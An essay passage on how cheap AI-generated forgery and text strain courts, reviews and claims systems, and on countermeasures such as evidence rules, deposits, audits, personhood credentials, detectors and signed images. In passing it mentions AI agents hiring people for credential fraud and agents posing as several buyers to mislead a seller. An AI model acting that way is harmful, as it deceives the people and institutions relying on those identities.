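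Several ordinary rules of evidence rely on forgery usually being too much trouble. In US federal courts, a witness who has heard someone speak can identify that person's voice on a recording, but voice cloning makes such identifications less reliable. Details in a message that fit the supposed sender can help show who wrote it, but a language model given a few real messages can write months of new ones with the right nicknames and complaints. Businesses can introduce routine records with a signed certificate instead of a live witness. AI weakens this safeguard less, because a named person still has to sign the certificate and risk punishment if it is false.

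A forged conversation is also vulnerable because the other person's phone contains no matching messages. But if that person has replaced the phone or deleted old messages, they will struggle to prove that the conversation never happened.

AI also affects how much time judges have to notice such problems. It helps some people without lawyers explain their cases, according to Northwestern Buffett Institute's *AI and Authenticity in Courts*, but leads others to file more and longer documents. Most invented legal citations are unchecked errors rather than deliberate lies, but courts punish them too. In a California case described in Proskauer's *Quinteros v. Harbor Distrib., LLC* (2026), the lawyers had to pay $6,000.

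### Forged exhibits

The best-documented AI forgery comes from *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a civil case in Alameda County, California. The plaintiffs, who represented themselves, tried to win without a trial by asking for summary judgment, a ruling based on the written evidence. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine of their exhibits, according to her order, which EDRM quotes. Two were videos in which a woman named Geri Haas appeared to give testimony. Her face showed no expression and the picture looped. The judge could compare the videos with another exhibit that seemed to show the real Haas. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* adds that the woman's mouth did not match her words and that the judge found her speech monotone and "generally robotic".

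Another clue was the file's metadata, the information a device stores with a recording, which listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). Apple's AI features arrived with iOS 18 and needed a much newer phone, so they could not explain the video. Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits, then ended their case in September 2025. She wrote that the court had "zero tolerance" for passing off deepfakes (realistic AI-made recordings) as evidence, according to Legal Tech News' *Alameda County Judge Says Plaintiff Used AI-Generated Fake Evidence, Tosses Case* (2025).

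Kolakowski caught a poor forgery. Video generators have improved since, and a careful forger can edit metadata. Having Haas testify in court would have been a better test, because it would have worked equally well against a perfect video.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential informant in Texas who gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. The accused had no chance to challenge the material at that stage, because a grand jury, which decides whether to indict, hears only the prosecution's side. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material.

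Deepfake evidence seems rare in federal courts, or at least judges rarely hear about it. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges in January 2026. Of the 931 who responded, 15 had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. As Brinsa points out, the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, which handle most family disputes, and a Virginia state judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

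### Real recordings called fake

A party can also dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. This gives dishonest people an advantage that lawyers call the "liar's dividend". Dismissing a recording takes even less effort than forging one, because the liar doesn't have to make anything that an expert could later examine. A criminal defendant only has to create reasonable doubt, not persuade the jury that the recording is fake.

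Jurors may already be inclined to doubt real video. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, sorted 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts into authentic and AI-generated. They did slightly worse than chance overall. They too often accepted fake images and audio and dismissed genuine video and text. Legal training did not help. A jury may do better, because it also hears where a recording came from and who made it.

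Courts have responded inconsistently to unsupported claims of fakery. Mitchell describes a case in which the judge let the defense ask a government agent whether AI had manipulated a video, even though the defense lawyer could offer no support. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes stricter rulings by other judges. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that barred a defendant from showing jurors how easily people can fake text messages, because he had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. In 2021, a New York federal court overturned a judgment for a defendant whose lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without any basis.

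Professional rules already require lawyers to have a basis for what they assert, and Mitchell suggests that judges remind them of this duty. Lawyers therefore risk something by making baseless claims, but the rules do not bind a defendant who appears without a lawyer.

### Proposed US rules

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in US federal courts and serve as a model for the states. An advisory committee chaired by Judge Jesse Furman has been studying AI since 2023 and has drafted two rules.

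Draft Rule 707 is about unreliable machines rather than liars. An expert who relies on AI must already show that it is reliable, but a police officer who merely ran a facial recognition program might avoid that test. The rule would apply the same standard to the program's output when no expert testifies. Of 59 written comments on the first version, three supported it without reservation, 27 favored changes, and 27 opposed it. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony (WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026)). The committee has since revised the draft so that a party would normally need an expert to explain how the system works.

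The law professor Jeffrey Bellin agrees that there is a gap. No rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin looks for the solution in the hearsay rule, which restricts evidence of what somebody said outside court. Furman's committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply, because its usual remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

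At present, a party who offers a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. A witness who recognizes the people in it can be enough, even if the other side has good reason to suspect a forgery. Under draft Rule 901(c), if the opponent produced evidence that AI had fabricated the video, the party offering it would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

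Supporters of the rule argue that AI fakes are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to a jury. Delfino (2025) adds that witnesses and metadata checks may not expose them. Opponents on the committee reply that judges have always dealt with forgeries, and that anyone who knowingly offers one commits a crime. The Justice Department fears that the rule would encourage deepfake claims and force prosecutors to routinely hire experts. Starling Lab (2026) reports a similar view, that courts should not raise the standard until it is clear what they would be stopping. On the evidence so far, waiting is reasonable in federal courts, but the case for it is weaker in family and small claims courts, which the survey did not cover.

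Another practical difficulty with the draft is that if nobody can detect a good fake, an opponent may be unable to produce the evidence that would trigger the stricter test. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has listed other grounds for suspicion, including inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, and a missing original. These would help mainly against careless forgers and could also count against an honest person who has only a forwarded copy of a threatening voicemail.

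The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish either draft for comment, and held a discussion with experts in Boston on October 15. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she did not expect a scientific method of detecting AI images to exist in the future, according to Brinsa. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Even if the committee had published Rule 901(c) last summer, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

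Canada has moved faster by giving judges advice instead of waiting for new law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the Council's nonbinding guidance on how existing principles apply to deepfakes. Under the guidance, judges should decide claims of fakery from the rest of the evidence, rather than accept them just because the technology exists or dismiss them without considering that evidence. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 case in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police camera footage had been manipulated. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province is also drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes for civil cases, and expected to have the text ready in November 2026.

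## Ways to protect honesty when lying is cheap

Most institutions can't put every claimant under oath or in front of an opposing lawyer, but they can make lying less profitable. In the earlier example, a language model cut the cost of preparing a false claim to 50 cents, and the liar gained $43.50 on average. Changing any one of the four terms in that calculation far enough removes the gain.

| Term | Now | Where the lie stops paying | A way to change it |
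|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, *p* | 10% | about 37% | Audits |
| Penalty, *F* | $100 | $535 | Deposits |
| Cost of preparing the lie, *c* | $0.50 | $44 | Fees |
| Gain, *b* | $60 | about $12 | Smaller rewards |

Reducing what people can gain by lying is the simplest change, because nobody has to work out who is lying. The curl project did this when it stopped paying for bug reports. But lowering a payment from $60 to $12 also lowers it for honest claimants.

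### Deposits and mistaken checks

An institution can require a deposit with each claim and return it unless it finds the claim false. In the example, a $435 deposit would raise the penalty for lying from $100 to $535. The institution already holds the deposit, so it does not have to trace the liar to collect it. Switching names does not help a liar avoid the loss, because each name needs its own deposit.

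If checks never made mistakes, honest people would lose only the use of their deposit for a while. The table shows the average value of a truthful claim when checks do make mistakes and the wrongly accused pay the full $535.

| Share of truthful claims wrongly rejected | Truthful claim for $60 | Truthful claim for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60.00 | $10.00 |
| 2% | $48.10 | −$0.90 |
| 5% | $30.25 | −$17.25 |
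| 10% | $0.50 | −$44.50 |

If the check wrongly rejects 2% of truthful claims, someone with a truthful $10 claim is better off not making it. At 10%, the check rejects honest people as often as liars, so no deposit can deter liars without also deterring honest people. A larger deposit makes up for a low detection rate only if the check rejects honest people much less often than it catches liars. An institution should therefore reduce wrongful rejections, for example by offering an appeal, before it raises the deposit.

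Many honest people also do not have $435 to spare. Borrowing it on a credit card at 24% a year costs about $9 a month. If the institution keeps the deposits that people lose, it profits from rejecting claims, so the money should go to somebody else.

### Fees and computational work

A fee of $43.50 would also stop the lie, but it would deter honest people with smaller claims, as the effort of writing once did. Fees are easier to justify when each lie is worth very little and the liar has to tell many of them, as with junk email.

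In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed requiring email senders to spend computing time instead of money. They rejected ordinary fees because a note to a friend should not cost as much as a stamp. The sender's computer would solve a moderately hard puzzle, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. One of their puzzles is to find a square root in arithmetic that uses only remainders after division by a very large prime number. This takes roughly a thousand multiplications to solve and one to check.

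Each puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender cannot reuse an answer. If a puzzle takes ten seconds, a person writing to a colleague hardly notices the delay, but one computer can send only 8,640 messages a day. Recipients could exempt regular correspondents from the puzzles, and approved bulk senders could pay a fee for a shortcut.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. If spammers could charge a tenth of a cent per message, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day, or one every 43 seconds. But spammers also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 messages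 a day, or one every six minutes or so.

Those limits are above the average, but many honest people send far more than average in a busy hour. Laurie and Clayton studied about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the looser limit would have hindered 5% of legitimate senders and the stricter one 13%. According to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the idea unusable. CircleID also describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to give harder puzzles to computers with no history of sending mail, because more than 95% of newly active senders were sending spam. This would spare established senders but leave honest newcomers with the most work.

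Computing time is an even worse deterrent when a single lie is worth a lot. Laurie and Clayton estimate that the full cost of running a spammer's computer is at most a dollar a day. At that price, adding $43.50 to the cost of a false claim would take six weeks of computing, and an honest claimant's computer would have to run just as long.

Charging money instead of relying on effort also selects people partly by wealth. Effort selected them mainly by interest, because everyone has the same number of hours in a day. Suppose a student whose time is worth $10 an hour would spend up to four hours, or $40 of her time, writing to a professor, while a lawyer whose time is worth $200 an hour would spend up to 15 minutes, or $50 of his. If a good letter takes two hours, only the student writes. If the professor instead charges $45 to read a letter, only the lawyer pays.

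Effort was never a perfectly fair test. An essay published by O'Reilly gives the example of handwritten books, whose scarcity was some evidence that they deserved attention but also reflected who had a patron and who could read Latin.

### One person, one account

Fees and puzzles cannot stop a rich liar from posing as many people. Douceur proved this in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for computers that know one another only through messages. If each new member must pass a test of resources, someone with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest member can create a thousand identities. If members take the test at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of identities. Vouching does not solve this, because impostors who get in can vouch for others, as in open-source projects. Douceur concluded that large systems need a trusted authority to certify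 identities, because the alternatives require conditions that are unrealistic at that scale.

A proof of personhood uses such an authority without telling every website who its users are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. First, the issuer, which might be a tax office, gives each person at most one credential. Second, the person can prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing which one, and they appear there under a pseudonym that no other website can link to them, even with the issuer's help. The pseudonym stays the same on that website, so a person cannot open a second account or return after a ban. This restores much of the penalty *F* that liars could escape by changing names.

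Each person can get only one credential from each issuer, so a website that accepts five issuers may admit the same person five times. Adler and colleagues expect the credentials to resist AI because a language model cannot visit an office or break modern cryptography.

The largest private scheme, World, photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb. By its own count, it had verified about 18 million people (Porcelli, 2026, *Clear Human Web*), compared with 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Its foundation raised $52 million this summer to expand the system across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). World has also introduced tools for banks and for checking AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

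European Union law requires every member state to provide residents with a free digital identity wallet. Porcelli proposes that the wallet show its owner's identity once, to a single issuer, and receive a limited number of anonymous tokens to spend on websites. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it cannot tell later where somebody used one. However, current wallet designs let a person hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer, or delete one and get another, so the limit applies to each pseudonym and not yet to each person.

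### Privacy, exclusion and rented identities

Even if websites learn nothing, somebody has to check people when they enroll. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft World design that would check returning users by sending their raw biometric data to a protected part of a cloud server, although World's existing face check runs on the user's phone. Collections of identity documents also attract thieves. IDScan, which scans such documents, confirmed a breach after 170 million of them appeared for sale (McConvey, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*). In Porcelli's design, a government that ran the issuer would learn who holds tokens, though not what those people read, and could stop a person from getting more.

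Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics, and readers might dismiss anyone who posts without them. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but a person still has to visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

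People can also rent out their identities. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, studied Idena, a network that gave each person one account. Every one to three weeks, all its members solved six picture puzzles within the same two minutes, which met Douceur's requirement to test everyone at once. Bots did not pass the tests during the study. Idena also locked up a fifth of each member's earnings to discourage account sales, because a seller could always withdraw that money and destroy the account.

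This worked against selling accounts but not against renting them. Organizers paid people to keep solving the puzzles and took control of their accounts. The rewards were only $2 to $14 per session, but 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts by May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, which makes this frank account of its failure more believable.

Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median of $25. If the liar in the earlier example had to rent an identity for $25 per claim, the average gain would fall from $43.50 to $18.50. The fee would deter liars who expect to gain less than $25, but this one would still profit on average. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that such credentials protect a system only to the extent that people cannot resell or share them and automated agents cannot generate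 them.

A proof of personhood shows that a person exists, but not that the person wrote the text or is telling the truth. The people in Facebook groups whom Amazon sellers paid for reviews would all have qualified. A credential can limit a liar to one fake review of a hotel, and it makes a count of reviewers or petition signers more reliable, but it doesn't make a single insurance claim more believable.

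### Software that looks for AI text

Software that recognizes AI-written text is the most obvious way to raise the detection rate, but the early versions were poor. OpenAI's detector recognized 26% of AI-written text in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The company withdrew it in July 2023. That year, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, but rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren.

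Detectors have since improved. In 2025, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared several and found that the best one, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, even on passages under 50 words and on text disguised by other software. This is good evidence about the models and disguising software of 2025, but developers have had more than a year to improve both.

There is also a mathematical limit. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for any detector,

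share of AI text caught ≤ share of human text wrongly flagged + *d*

where *d* measures how much the two kinds of text differ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If *d* is 0.2 and an institution tolerates false accusations against 1% of honest writers, it can catch at most 21% of AI text. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied that small differences add up, so *d* grows with the length of the text. This helps with a scientific paper more than with a 33-word review. Schneier and Sanders, writing on Schneier on Security, expect that publications that want only human work will eventually have to limit submissions to authors they trust.

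As with reviews and public comments, even a perfect detector would find AI use, not lies. Suppose 5% of job applicants lie, and 90% of the liars and 60% of the honest applicants use AI to write. The detector would flag 61.5% of all applicants, and only about 7% of those would be liars. An employer who rejected everyone flagged would turn away roughly 13 honest people for each liar. Detection makes sense where using AI is itself the offense, as at *Clarkesworld* or under ICML's strict reviewing policy. The hidden phrases used at ICML also gave much better proof of AI use than writing style can.

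### Signed pictures

An institution can ask for evidence that a picture is genuine instead of looking for signs of forgery. C2PA, a standard that camera and software companies developed together, attaches a signed record to an image. The camera calculates a short code from the picture and signs it with a secret key. If anyone changes the picture, the code no longer matches. Approved editing software can add its own signed entry describing the change.

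A camera's signature shows which device produced a file, but not whether the scene was staged. A camera will sign a photograph of an edited picture on a screen, or a photograph of a laptop that its owner poured coffee over on purpose. Devices can also have flaws. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make it sign a picture it had not taken.

A missing signature is weak evidence of a lie, because many honest people own cameras that do not sign pictures, and many apps remove the signed record when someone sends a picture. C2PA is therefore most useful when an institution can supply the camera or the app, as an insurer can for its own inspectors. It also suits professionals such as news photographers, who can choose equipment that signs pictures and keep the original files.

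### Random audits

An audit checks the facts behind a claim. If the institution picks claims to audit at random, a liar cannot avoid being checked by writing well. In the example, suppose an audit costs $20 and always exposes a lie, and the institution has no other checks.

| Penalty | Share of claims to audit | Average audit cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 37% | $7.44 |
| $535 | 10% | $2.00 |
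| $1,000 | 5.6% | $1.12 |
| $5,890 | 1% | $0.20 |

A moderate penalty with more audits is safer than the large penalty and few audits in the last row. Many people could not pay $5,890, and losing that much over a mistaken audit would be a disaster for an honest person. However, auditing fewer claims lets the institution spend more on each audit, which should reduce mistakes.

Random audits also show an institution how much lying it misses, which totals of removed reviews or detected insurance fraud cannot show. If it audits 500 accepted claims and finds ten false ones, the share of all accepted claims that are false is probably between 1% and 4%. It can repeat the audit a year later to see whether AI has made the problem worse. For these estimates, it has to choose claims at random rather than audit the ones software flagged as suspicious.

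### Does AI favor the truth?

Some people expect AI to make lying harder in the long run. A real event leaves traces in many places, such as a bank's records, a phone's location and a neighbor's camera. These traces agree because they have the same cause. A liar has to invent a story that fits all of them, including records he has never seen, and each new record is another chance to be caught. Comparing records used to take an investigator days, but AI can do it in minutes, so institutions will be able to check claims that were once too small to investigate.

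More independent records make a lie more likely to be exposed, as long as the records exist. If each has a 20% chance of contradicting a lie, three records expose it 49% of the time and ten expose it 89% of the time. Three would be enough to stop the lie in the example. Cheaper checks also help. For the £400 laptop claims described earlier, a £150 inspection breaks even only if 37.5% of claims are false. If an AI agent could settle a claim for £5 by contacting the shop and the manufacturer, checking would break even at 1.25%.

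Experiments on debate between AI systems offer some further support. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. But the models could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. The truth had an advantage partly because both sides had to argue from a text neither could alter.

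O'Reilly's essay objects that AI has made claims easier to produce without making them much easier to check, and that an AI judge may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the claim. This is a serious problem when a model judges a claim only by whether it sounds right. It matters less when the model checks with a hospital whether a study took place, because the answer comes from outside the model.

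Many of the claims that institutions accept cannot be checked against independent records. No record shows which candidate a survey respondent prefers, whether a hotel guest slept badly or whether an applicant really wants the job. Other claims can be checked only in part. A shop can confirm that it sold a laptop, but not that the owner spilled coffee on it by accident. Even a perfect system for comparing records would not expose lies about these things, and AI has made such lies easier to write.

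Records contain mistakes. If each one wrongly contradicts an honest person 2% of the time, ten records will produce at least one false contradiction for 18% of honest people. Institutions should therefore ask people about a contradiction before refusing their claims. A system that could check everyone's bank, phone and camera records would also expose far more than most small claims justify.

AI will probably make it harder to lie about events that other people have recorded, especially when the liar cannot alter the records and the institution has a right to see them. AI does not make it harder to lie about opinions, intentions or private experiences.

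### Asking for presence or work

An institution can also replace evidence that AI has made easy to fake with an in-person meeting. A half-hour meeting costs a liar $12.50 if his time is worth $25 an hour. That alone would not stop the lie in the example, but it would lower the detection rate needed to stop it from 37% to about 29%, and the meeting itself may expose some liars. Meetings also limit how many lies one person can tell, because a thousand half-hour meetings take 500 hours. Honest people bear the same cost, plus any travel, so meetings suit important claims better than small ones. A video call gives weaker protection, since an AI agent might eventually attend a thousand at once.

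Sometimes the institution can ask for the work instead of a description of it. A programmer who says that a program crashes can send a short test that makes it crash. The maintainer can run the test without needing to trust the programmer or know whether AI helped. This works only if running the test is safe and takes less time than reading a long report. Asking for the work would not have exposed Jia Tan, whose early changes to xz were useful.

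### Paying for truthful opinions

Opinions leave nothing to check, but a scoring rule can still reward honest reports of them. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share who gave the answer / share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is a type of average, the geometric mean, of everyone's predictions. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people expected. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

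This rewards honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be one that 60% of guests like or one that only 20% like. Someone who liked it should expect about 50% of guests to agree, while someone who disliked it should expect only 33% to have liked it. Someone who liked it therefore has reason to think that other people underestimate how many did. If there are many guests and the others answer honestly, the average scores are:

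| Guest's real opinion | Says "I liked it" | Says "I disliked it" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Disliked it | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Telling the truth scores higher in both rows. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method to ask more than 2,000 psychologists about their research practices. For some of them, donations to charity depended on their scores. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Nobody knows the true figure, but it seems unlikely that many people would falsely confess to fraud for a donation.

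The reward has to outweigh whatever the liar gains elsewhere. A guest who disliked the restaurant loses 0.33 points on average by lying, so the reward would have to be about $133 per point to offset a $43.50 gain. The method is more practical for surveys, where most people have no stake in the result and need only a small reason to answer honestly.

Collusion is a greater weakness. Suppose 16 of 80 honest guests liked the restaurant, and the owner adds 20 false identities that all say they liked it but predict that only 20% of guests will. Now 36% report liking it, compared with a predicted share of about 32%. The fake guests score 0.11 for their answers, while the honest guests who disliked the food score −0.03. If both parts of the score count equally, the fakes lose about 0.07 for their poor predictions, but their total is still positive. The rule therefore rewards them for lying, and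 it can't work without a limit on false identities. Even with one account per person, a group of real guests could collude in the same way.

### When honest people use AI too

An institution that treats AI use as a warning sign will increasingly suspect people who have done nothing wrong. Deposits, random audits, purchase checks on reviews and inspections of damaged cars avoid this because they depend on whether a claim is true, not on how somebody wrote it.

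An institution that tests ability has to decide whether it needs to know what people can do with AI or without it. An employer whose programmers all use AI learns more from a work trial in which applicants may use it too. A medical school that needs students to recognize an emergency without help still has to test them without AI. If it allowed AI, the scores could overstate what students can do unaided, even if no one cheated.

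Honest people may also want AI agents to act for them, and a limit of one account per person can allow this. In Porcelli's design, an agent uses its owner's tokens, and a website cannot tell whether the person or the agent is visiting. Adler and colleagues suggest linking all of a person's agents to one credential without revealing the person's name. A buyer on an auction site could then send an agent to negotiate, but could not send ten that pose as separate buyers and make low offers to convince the seller that the item is worth little. If the agent cheats, the site can suspend its owner.
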